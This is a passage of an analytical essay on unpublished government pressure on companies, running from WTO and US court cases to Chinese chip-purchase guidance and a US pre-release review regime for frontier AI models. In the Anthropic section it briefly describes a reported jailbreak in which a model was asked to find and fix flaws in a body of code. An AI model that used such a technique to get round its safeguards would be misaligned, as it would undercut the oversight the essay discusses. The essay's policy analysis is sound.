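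The panel could draw these inferences from the government's silence because other evidence had already established that the agreements existed and described what some of them contained. If the complainants had brought only a rumour, a refusal to produce documents would have shown little, because the documents might never have existed.

The complainants still had to show that dozens of different bargains were parts of one policy. The demands varied by company and followed no known criteria, so they could have looked like improvised deals. But the President, the industry minister and the trade secretary had publicly described a policy of "managed trade", and the demands served its stated aims of replacing imports and reducing trade deficits. Japan also asked for a ruling on the policy as such, not just its past uses, so it had to prove the policy's precise content and that it would apply generally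 and in future. The panel found that Japan had proved both.

Argentina appealed and lost. The WTO's members adopted the ruling on 26 January 2015, as the American Society of International Law (ASIL) reported.

Argentina and Japan both lost largely because their officials had advertised their influence, Argentina's to voters and Japan's to an ally. Chinese officials gave complainants no such statements about rare earths in 2010.

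### The vitamin C case

Governments accused in trade disputes usually deny giving orders, but in an American lawsuit over vitamin C, the Chinese government insisted that it had given them. In 2005, American buyers sued Chinese manufacturers under American antitrust law for having agreed since late 2001 to fix prices and limit exports. The manufacturers said Chinese law had required this. China's Ministry of Commerce supported them in a brief, saying that exporters had to coordinate through a trade chamber that the ministry supervised.

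The buyers replied that the ministry had cited no written law ordering a price-fixing agreement. The chamber had announced that the manufacturers had reached a "self-regulated" agreement without government intervention, and China had told the WTO that it gave up export administration of vitamin C at the end of 2001. The ministry said that "self-discipline" in Chinese regulation refers to a system of control under official supervision and does not leave firms free to choose.

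The trial judge did not accept the ministry's account as conclusive, and in 2013 a jury found for the buyers, who were awarded about $147 million. An appeals court threw out the award in 2016. It held that American courts must defer to a foreign government's reasonable account of its own law when that government takes part in the case.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule in *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical* (2018). A court owes a foreign government's account "respectful consideration" but need not treat it as conclusive. How much weight it deserves depends on several things:

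- how clear, thorough and well supported the statement is;
- its context and purpose;
- how transparent the country's legal system is;
- the role and authority of the official or body making it;
- whether it fits what the government has said before.

The ministry's account carried authority but was inconsistent, and its purpose was suspect because it was trying to protect Chinese companies from a large award. The manufacturers still won again in 2021, when the appeals court applied the new standard and decided, by two votes to one, that Chinese law had required them to fix prices. The court dismissed the case out of comity, the practice by which courts avoid intruding on another country's sovereign affairs.

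The result does not show that officials forced anyone. American judges treat the content of foreign law as a legal question that they decide themselves, and a rule can require something that nobody enforces. The manufacturers may have welcomed the requirement, as Japan's steelmakers welcomed the output limits they had asked MITI for in 1965.

### Threats and persuasion in American speech cases

American courts also hear cases about informal pressure, in which officials press one private party to silence another. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from suppressing speech, but officials may argue against it and try to persuade others to stop carrying it. Judges therefore have to distinguish persuasion from coercion.

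*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for the young. The commission could not ban books or punish anyone, but its notices thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books and testified that he did so to avoid going to court. The Supreme Court held that the scheme was unconstitutional, because people do not lightly ignore officials' "thinly veiled threats". The evidence was unusually clear because the notices were in writing, the threat was visible and a distributor was willing to explain his decision.

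In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, had privately told the insurance market Lloyd's in 2018 that she would be less interested in pursuing its unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed. A plaintiff must show conduct that, in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" in order to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's wording, tone and regulatory power, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

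At that stage the Court had to assume that the NRA's account of the meeting was true. In July 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from the claim anyway, because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. The appeals court therefore did not have to decide what she had said to Lloyd's.

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social-media users claimed that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The record ran to more than 26,000 pages and included blunt emails from the White House. The Supreme Court ruled against them six to three, without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the claim, because they had not linked the restrictions on their own posts to what officials had said.

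Causation was hard to prove because the platforms had their own reasons to restrict posts. They had begun restricting false claims about Covid-19 before much of the contact with officials, and they sometimes refused officials' requests. The plaintiffs also wanted an order against future pressure, so they had to show that a platform would probably restrict them again because of the government. The three dissenting justices thought that one plaintiff, a health activist whom Facebook had repeatedly restricted, had shown enough.

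Testimony from the platforms might not have settled the matter. Two months after the ruling, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company Meta, wrote to Congress that officials had "repeatedly pressured" Meta's staff for months over Covid-19 content. He added that the decisions to remove posts had been Meta's own. Both statements can be true, and managers may not know what they would have decided without the pressure.

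### How much each tribunal required

These tribunals differed most over whether a complainant had to show that the pressure changed what firms did.

| Case | What one side had to show | Did it have to show that the pressure worked? |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese chips | Firms had reason to comply, and the restraint depended on the government | Yes, for the industry as a whole |
| Hynix | The government gave banks responsibility or used its authority over them | The banks had to have provided the money |
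| Argentina | The content of the demands, and that they came from the state | No, if importing depended on meeting them |
| Vitamin C | Chinese law required price-fixing (for the manufacturers to show) | No |
| *Vullo* | A reasonable listener could have heard a threat | Not to establish coercion |
| *Murthy* | Officials caused restrictions on a particular speaker and probably would again | Yes, speaker by speaker |

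The EEC would probably have lost its 1988 case under the *Murthy* standard. It never had to show that a particular meeting at MITI led a named Japanese company to charge a named European buyer more. The *Murthy* plaintiffs might also have struggled under the 1988 test, because the platforms were already removing posts for their own reasons and so were not "essentially dependent" on the government.

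A complainant can more easily prove that pressure changed how a whole industry behaved than how one firm did. Differences between individual firms tend to cancel out across an industry, and the period before officials intervened provides a baseline, as the autumn of 1986 did for the chipmakers. When officials have approached only one or two firms, such evidence is usually missing, and the case may depend on whether someone inside a firm will testify.

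## China's unpublished instructions to AI firms

Outsiders know about the Chinese government's private instructions to AI firms mostly from unnamed people who talked to Reuters, Bloomberg, the *Financial Times* or The Information, a technology news site. The reports describe letters and meetings but do not reproduce them. Readers cannot tell what motive a source had, or whether two outlets relied on the same person. If they did, the second report adds no evidence, as in the Hynix example. Evidence with a different origin, such as a chipmaker's accounts, is therefore more useful.

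Most of the reports concern Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips. Since 2022 American export rules have kept its best products out of China, so it has designed weaker versions for Chinese buyers, including the H20.

### Discouraging the H20

In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that several Chinese regulators had recently used window guidance to steer companies away from the H20 and towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon. It named only the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The account in the Taipei Times does not give the number of sources, but one said a trade group had also passed on the message. The sources said Beijing had chosen guidance over a ban because it did not want to handicap its own AI start-ups or escalate tensions with the United States.

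According to one source, some firms ignored the guidance and rushed to buy H20s before an expected American ban, while also buying Huawei chips to please Beijing. Nvidia declined to comment. Its revenue from China, including Hong Kong, was about $3.7 billion in the quarter to July 2024, over 30% more than a year earlier. This fits the claim that firms kept buying, but it doesn't show how many would have bought without the guidance. Part of the quarter may also have passed before the guidance was issued.

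The United States effectively banned H20 sales in 2025 and then reversed the decision that summer. Within weeks, Chinese authorities were sending companies notices discouraging them from using the chip. The notices most strongly discouraged its use in government and national-security work, by state or private companies, but did not ban the H20 outright. Bloomberg's article on the notices, republished by Advisor Perspectives, drew on interviews with more than half a dozen people, the most that any of the chip reports discloses.

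According to one of these people, some letters asked companies why they bought H20s instead of Chinese chips, whether they needed to, and whether they had found security problems. Answering tells officials who is buying and requires a manager to write down a justification that officials may later dispute, even though the questions forbid nothing. Romans argued that suasion works only if the authorities can spot the firms that refuse, and a questionnaire is an easy way to do that.

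Nvidia replied that the H20 "is not a military product or for government infrastructure", which addressed the security concern but did not deny that the notices existed. MIIT and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, did not respond to Bloomberg's faxes. Cambricon's shares rose by their daily limit of 20% on the news. Investors evidently believed the report, but the rise does not corroborate it because they had no separate knowledge of the notices.

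### From advice to orders

Reports from the autumn of 2025 described firmer instructions. Bloomberg Law's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported that in mid-September the CAC told Alibaba and other companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. The article cited an unspecified number of "people familiar with the matter". The chip is made for workstations but can also run AI, and Nvidia had designed it to stay within American export limits. Several companies had indicated that they would buy tens of thousands of the chips. Because companies were still testing the chip, analysts had no record of normal sales to compare with any fall.

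In November Reuters reported that regulators had told state-funded data centres less than 30% complete to remove any foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would review projects closer to completion case by case. eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers* (2025) recounts the story, which rested on two sources. One of them said a project in a northwestern province had stopped before construction began because it planned to use Nvidia chips. The report named neither the project nor the province, which makes the claim hard to check.

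The 30% threshold fits the compliance condition. An operator can change chips cheaply when a data centre is barely started, but would have to replace hardware and rewrite software when it is nearly finished. Officials apparently asked for full compliance only where the cost of complying, C, was low. The instruction could still affect much of the market. Reuters' review of government tenders found that AI data centres had drawn more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021, and most large ones had received some.

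eWeek also repeats Nvidia's statement that its share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% in 2022 to zero. That figure is poor evidence for the November instruction. American export rules had already blocked Nvidia's best chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was citing the loss of the Chinese market in lobbying Washington to relax them.

### The H200 directive

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which is more powerful than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25% cut. Chinese instructions became easier to detect because American law was now less of an obstacle to sales.

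In early January 2026 The Information reported that China had asked some companies to halt orders for H200 chips. A week later, citing two people with direct knowledge, it reported that officials would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. According to Kachwala's summary for Reuters, the second report described the directive as "deliberately vague". Firms were to buy the chips only when "necessary", and officials did not explain what that meant. They planned to meet more companies to deliver the same message.

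This was the first of the chip reports to describe an approval requirement. Firms can ignore advice and still order chips, as some did in 2024, but if they need permission to import a chip, they cannot legally take delivery without it. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, had to approve each purchase.

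The policy loosened a little in the summer. In July The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s to train AI models. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and they wanted firms to prioritise Chinese processors for inference (running trained models).

In August the *Financial Times*, citing two people, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 American-licensed chips. Regulators wanted companies to keep most of these chips off the mainland and were directing them to Hong Kong. According to Tom's Hardware, Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them.

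Most of the chips were still awaiting import approval in November. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). Three people said Beijing had let some chips in. One of them said several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, which matches the *Financial Times* figure, though both figures may come from the same person. MIIT and the NDRC did not respond.

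### Checking the reports against American records

The American government's licensing records are the best check on these accounts, because officials compiled them for other purposes. In November 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives released tables from BIS, the American export-control office. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved exports of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. The tables, dated 11 May, mark these transactions "Approved, not shipped". Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent each had approval for 75,000 Nvidia chips.

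In July Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The tables support his statement, although his agency had approved the licences and a low figure would reassure critics of the sales.

Together, these records make it unlikely that American licensing alone held up the chips, because buyers had approval and were still not receiving them. Other American conditions might have caused some delay, since the chips needed independent testing in the United States before export. Prices suggest that Chinese firms had not lost interest. By the end of October 2026, a mainland seller was offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters'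 sources. This was an asking price, and shortages of other parts could also have raised it.

Nvidia's sales figures support the reports of partial approval. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), interim chief executive Colette Kress said on a 17 November earnings call that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October.

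That sum also implies that most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong were not part of the quarter's sales, since their average price would otherwise have been only $4,000. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a Chinese university agreed in October to pay 437,350 yuan, more than $60,000, for each of two H200 cards. At $60,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 40,000. Large customers probably paid much less, so Nvidia may have sold up to about 100,000, which is compatible with several companies receiving 10,000 each. The *Financial Times* had reported in August that Nvidia itself was holding about 500,000 H200s.

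The university purchase fits the research exception reported in January, but one contract for two cards is weak evidence for it. The purchase came after officials had relaxed the policy, and the procurement record does not show how the cards entered the country.

Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast, but did not say why. Beijing's refusal to approve large imports is an obvious explanation, but Nvidia was also under political pressure at home, and Huang had resigned the week before. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, said "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", which could refer to either government.

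Customs statistics are less useful here than they were for rare earths in 2010, because trade categories group AI chips with other processors and computer parts, and H200s take an indirect route. TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Under the deal with Trump, Nvidia then brings them into the United States, where it pays the 25% as a tariff, before they go on to Hong Kong or the mainland. An analyst could find them in several countries' figures or be unable to identify them in any.

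The Chinese ministries involved repeatedly ignored reporters' questions about chip instructions. Their silence proves little because, unlike Argentina before the trade panel, they had no duty to answer.

### How firms complied only in part

Chinese AI companies had good reason to resist the guidance. Biden administration officials estimated that losing the H20 would make running advanced models in China three to six times more expensive. That is a very high C in the compliance condition, and it affects the product the companies use to compete with one another.

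In 2024 Chinese firms behaved like the invented firm that does the easy half of a request. They bought some Huawei chips, which officials could see and might reward, but kept buying H20s for work that Huawei's chips did less well. Officials seem to have expected this. Bloomberg's sources said that Beijing also wanted its companies to build the best possible AI systems and would tolerate some foreign chips to achieve that. The continued H20 purchases may therefore have complied with the instruction as officials understood it, rather than defied it.

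By 2026 companies had less freedom to ignore instructions about the H200, but they could look for substitutes. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million units of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, which is less powerful than the H200 and complies with American rules. At list price, the orders were worth more than $35 billion, nearly 15 times Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China in the latest quarter. Some orders may not be delivered, and large buyers usually get discounts, but the companies plainly still wanted American chips.

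A year earlier the CAC had reportedly told Alibaba to cancel orders for a similar workstation chip. Officials had either decided to tolerate this class of product or not yet stepped in. The companies' shift resembles the way Japanese lending leaked from banks to insurers.

Three people told Reuters that intermediaries had also shipped small quantities of H200s to the mainland, but none gave a number. Because of these shipments, an outsider who knew exactly how many H200s the NDRC had approved would still not know how many of the chips Chinese companies had.

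### Travel and foreign ownership

In 2026 China expanded its travel curbs to leading AI staff at private firms, who need official approval for trips abroad, according to The Straits Times. Such a rule is hard to detect from outside. A researcher who misses a foreign conference may have failed to get approval, but may also have lacked a visa or had a deadline. Attendance could be compared with that of Chinese academics in the same field, but a difference might arise because firms told their staff to stay home without waiting for officials.

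Government action on company ownership leaves clearer evidence. In April 2026 the NDRC ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. In early June the authorities issued new rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, cites three people who said officials were also investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export-control law. Manus did not comment.

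### Limiting foreign access to Chinese models

The same Reuters story, from early July 2026, said that Chinese authorities had met with technology companies over the previous month about restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced AI models. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks and NDRC officials attended. Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai took part. None of the companies or agencies responded to Reuters.

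Reuters had three sources for the meetings and fewer for what the participants discussed. Two of the sources said officials feared that Anthropic's Mythos, which is designed for cybersecurity work, could find weaknesses in Chinese software and that Washington might use it against China.

The officials were discussing blocking models before release and deciding who could use them, but existing regulation gave them no standard procedure for either, according to *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) by the research firm Trivium China. This makes it more likely that they met to consult on a future rule than to deliver an instruction.

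About three months later, on 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a proposal to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. The measures for large models apply to those that meet criteria such as training compute of 10²⁶ operations (the calculations used to train the model), at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) or a place in the global top ten, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). The draft does not specify which rankings decide the top ten.

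The proposal makes it possible to check Reuters' account claim by claim.

| What Reuters reported in July | Sources | What the October measures contained |
|---|---|---|
| Officials were considering limits on overseas access to top models | 3 | Controls on moving the technology abroad, but none on customers' access through apps, websites or APIs (connections that let software use a model remotely) |
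| Limits could cover both closed models and more open ones | 2 | Large models above the thresholds, with simplified licensing for open-source exports |
| Limits might apply only to future models | 2 | An exemption for technology that developers had already made public |
| Leaking or stealing AI technology could become a national-security offence | 1 | Nothing comparable in the export proposal |
| Officials might restrict who can fund AI start-ups | 1 | A duty to register some transfers that give a foreign entity ownership or effective control |

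The story has proved fairly accurate, especially the claims with more sources. But a reader in July could easily have expected foreigners to lose access to Chinese AI services, and the proposal does not restrict those services. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that Beijing prefers to keep intellectual property and research in China while selling access abroad. Because consultations are private, the public cannot tell whether officials planned this from the start or companies talked them out of something stricter.

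The ministries explained the proposal openly. The commerce ministry said the proposal was partly meant to stop the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own, and that most AI technology would remain free to export, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministries may have stayed silent about chips because the audiences differ. Exporters and their foreign partners need to know the rules for transferring technology, while a published ban on American chips would invite retaliation and a trade complaint.

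### Private decisions under a published rule

The October proposal was open for comment until 15 November, but one part took effect immediately. From 16 October, companies had to register certain transfers of technology, including licences for overseas use. Less than a week later Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could license their models abroad.

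*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that neither company immediately replied to Reuters' questions. The state-affiliated account's post is probably right, since the account would have little reason to invent an approval that the companies could deny. But the post was also meant to reassure readers that AI companies could carry on selling "as usual", so it would be weak evidence about whether any company had trouble registering.

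A published list also leaves officials to decide individual cases in private. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an earlier version of the list, separates technologies that nobody may export from those that may be exported under restrictions. It leaves the process for reviewing applications in the second group to other laws. The October draft would put 26 of its 40 proposed entries in that group.

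Researchers at big Chinese AI labs have already asked whether the rules cover training or running models on foreign-owned servers abroad, one person briefed on the matter told Reuters. The answer could matter a great deal to companies that cannot get enough chips at home. If officials reply to each lab separately, their replies will be new unpublished guidance on public rules.

### Which agencies give the instructions

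The reports attribute instructions to four main bodies.

| Agency | Usual role | Reported part in AI |
|---|---|---|
| MIIT | Industrial policy | Window guidance against the H20 in 2024 |
| CAC | Internet regulation | Order to cancel the RTX Pro 6000D; possibly the data-centre instruction |
| NDRC | State planning | Approval of H200 purchases; the Manus order; possibly the data-centre instruction |
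| Ministry of Commerce | Trade and export control | Talks on model access; the October proposal, with the science ministry |

Some of these attributions are uncertain. eWeek reports only that the regulators "believed to be involved" in the data-centre instruction included the CAC and the NDRC. Company sources may know what they were told to do but not which ministry decided it.

The agencies can place conflicting demands on a company. Under the October proposal, a Chinese developer can sell access to its models worldwide. Each new customer increases the computing power it needs for inference, for which officials want it to prioritise Chinese chips. Sales that one ministry allows therefore increase the developer's need for hardware that another is rationing. It could run its models in foreign data centres, but the labs' question about foreign-owned servers shows that they are unsure whether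 the rules allow this.

When one agency tolerates a purchase and another objects, the firm has to satisfy the one that can hurt it more. An outsider who learns only of the tolerant agency's position will wrongly conclude that the firm was free to buy.

### Why the instructions are vague

One explanation is that Beijing keeps its instructions vague on purpose, as The Information's sources said of the January directive. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, argued similarly in August 2025 that Beijing appeared to be "using regulatory uncertainty to create a captive market" big enough to absorb Huawei's output while still letting companies buy the H20s they needed.

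An example with invented numbers shows why this might appeal to officials. Suppose Chinese companies need 100,000 chips this year and Huawei can supply 60,000. Banning Nvidia's chips would leave the companies 40,000 short, but with no restrictions they might buy 90,000 from Nvidia and leave Huawei with 50,000 unsold. If officials tell companies to buy foreign chips only when "necessary" and rule on each request, they can let in about 40,000. They can cut that to 20,000 next year as Huawei expands, without announcing anything.

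The other explanation is that officials had not agreed among themselves, and officials who disagree can more easily accept the word "necessary" than a number. Bloomberg's sources said in 2024 that the government wanted Chinese chipmakers to gain market share and Chinese AI developers to have the best equipment. Those goals are hard to achieve together while domestic chips lag behind. In August 2025 a person with direct knowledge said officials were in early talks about whether to extend their strictest guidance to more uses. These reports show competing aims and an unsettled policy, but not a dispute between named agencies.

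Some of the vagueness may also come from how the instructions reach the public. A manager describing a meeting to a journalist from memory will probably omit details that the official gave.

Events in 2026 offer some support for both main explanations. In January firms heard "necessary" without a definition. By July, according to The Information, they had heard much more exact terms, with limited quantities, a preference for training and Chinese chips for inference. This suggests officials were still working out their policy in January. Even after settling some of the terms, they did not publish them, which is easier to explain if they wanted to keep their options open. The July terms also match the arrangement Heim had described, because they reserve for Chinese chipmakers the work their products do best.

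## The United States' unpublished framework for releasing AI models

Outsiders know about China's instructions to AI firms mainly through unnamed sources. For American policy in 2026 they also have an executive order, company statements and court filings. They still cannot read the central document, which sets out how the government reviews the most capable AI models before release.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the public can read | What it cannot read |
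|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | The full text | The classified benchmark that the order sets up |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models | The letter, since 16 June | The evidence behind it |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | OpenAI's statement | The government's request and the list of companies |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the restrictions on Anthropic | Press extracts from the letter | Any fuller agreement behind it |
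| 31 July | Date on the government's review framework | Its title and length | Its text |

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump came close to approving something stricter. The Next Web reported that on 21 May he scrapped a signing ceremony for a draft order that would have imposed a mandatory 90-day review before release. The order he signed on 2 June, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the review voluntary. It gave officials 60 days to set up a process with three parts:

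1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main electronic intelligence agency, then decides which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together select trusted partners to receive the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

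Under the order, the government's 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". Press accounts usually describe them as the 30 days before public release. The order doesn't limit the time between release to trusted partners and release to the public. A developer that gave the government its full 30 days and then spent 13 days with trusted partners, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, would release the model to the public 43 days after giving the government access.

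The same section states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* accordingly describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing.

This disclaimer limits only what officials may do under that one section. The order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export control, so the Commerce Department could stop Anthropic's models ten days later without breaching the order. The order also gives nobody enforceable rights, so a company that felt forced into the process could not sue under it.

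The order also does not specify what officials may do if they dislike what they find during the 30 days. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the review periods and the trusted-partner tier "could harden into de facto compliance expectations".

### Ninety minutes for Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) cites an unnamed official who said the administration had pressed the company to pause the release and the company had declined. RedState is a partisan conservative site, and its only source for this account had a reason to make the export controls look like a last resort. If the account is accurate, the government issued a binding order only after an informal request failed.

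Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance (PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*).

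The ninety-minute deadline, which would have expired at 6:51pm, is less well documented. It appears in *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued for the government's records. Anthropic did not mention a deadline in its statement.

The restriction covered only foreign nationals, but the company switched both models off for every customer, presumably because it could not sort its users by nationality in one evening. Fable 5 alone had reached hundreds of millions of people.

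Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to the company, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said the flaws it found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government has published no evidence that would let others judge how serious it was.

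The official quoted by RedState gave a different reason: the models should stay restricted until the government had hardened its own systems, which could take several weeks. A company can fix a jailbreak, but it cannot speed up repairs to government networks. The second reason would also justify holding back any rival model that was equally good at hacking.

The Commerce Department acted without the usual consultation among agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export-control office, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026).

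### How the restrictions ended

The government reopened access in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Fortune (2026) reported that the letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. Officials have not named the organisations in that group or explained how they chose them.

In a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, Reuters saw the letter, in which Lutnick said the restrictions ended after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. The Commerce Department had thus used a binding order to obtain promises that no published rule required. It is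 unclear whether breaking them would bring the order back.

The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week after a company, Legion LegalTech, sued over it. Judges may therefore never decide whether the order was lawful, and officials could use the same power again.

### GPT-5.6 and a request without an order

While Anthropic's models were still restricted, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to the single unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The source said the government stepped in because the model's abilities were "Mythos-like".

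OpenAI confirmed the request the next day, 26 June, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participation of about 20 companies. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected them to approve each customer.

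Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. That claim is doubtful if the official cited by RedState was right about the earlier request to Anthropic, unless officials made that request after the 9 June launch.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The compliance condition suggests how much room OpenAI had to refuse. Chief executive Sam Altman hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later, and Anthropic's shutdown had already lasted two weeks. Counting only lost days, the loss from agreeing (C) and the loss from an order (L) were about equal, so agreeing made sense only if OpenAI thought a refusal would almost certainly bring an order.

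OpenAI had other reasons to agree. Withdrawing a product that customers already use does more damage than launching one late, and Anthropic had faced a threat of prosecution. OpenAI was also helping the administration design a "repeatable process" for later releases, a considerable benefit to a company that expects to release many models. OpenAI's talks with the government began before the order to Anthropic, so fear of a similar order cannot fully explain its cooperation.

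OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, while press reports said the Commerce Department had cleared it. Both accounts can be accurate. Officials had asked OpenAI to wait, so the company could go ahead once it heard they had no further objection, without a signed approval. In practice, though, a clearance would work the same way. Axios' source had said in June that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

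### The August framework

An unnamed White House official announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. Axios reported the official's reason for keeping it private, which Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes: "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present, along with smaller firms, and *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) adds Google. Three sources told Axios that only companies taking part in the process would receive the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*).

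What outsiders know of the contents comes from people briefed on those meetings. Protect Democracy's memorandum summarises Axios' reporting on them:

- A covered model is a closed one, whose developer keeps its parameters private, with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security. The framework apparently does not define these terms clearly.
- During the 30-day review, the company's own employees would have only restricted access to the model.
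- The model would sit in a high-security environment that logs every access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review.

The restriction on employees could be the most burdensome term. A developer normally keeps testing a new model, and using it for its own work, until the day of release. The executive order mentions protection against insider risk but contains nothing this specific, so a company that had read only the order could badly underestimate the burden of taking part.

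The framework exempts open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download, although Mitchell reported that officials were considering whether to include them. The exemption is odd on security grounds, because a developer cannot withdraw a model once people have copied it. Officials may have wanted to avoid putting American open models at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who favours open models, had met Lutnick and President Trump the week before, but nobody has reported what he asked for.

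Companies outside the meeting might stay out of the review because they did not know enough about it, according to people who spoke to Semafor for *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). A start-up with a strong new model could not tell whether the framework covered it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to governing such important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

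It was also unclear whether the framework was finished. Forlini's sources described the text at the meeting as the current draft. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) noted that the benchmark for covered models appeared to have missed its 1 August deadline, though the White House said the framework was complete on schedule.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

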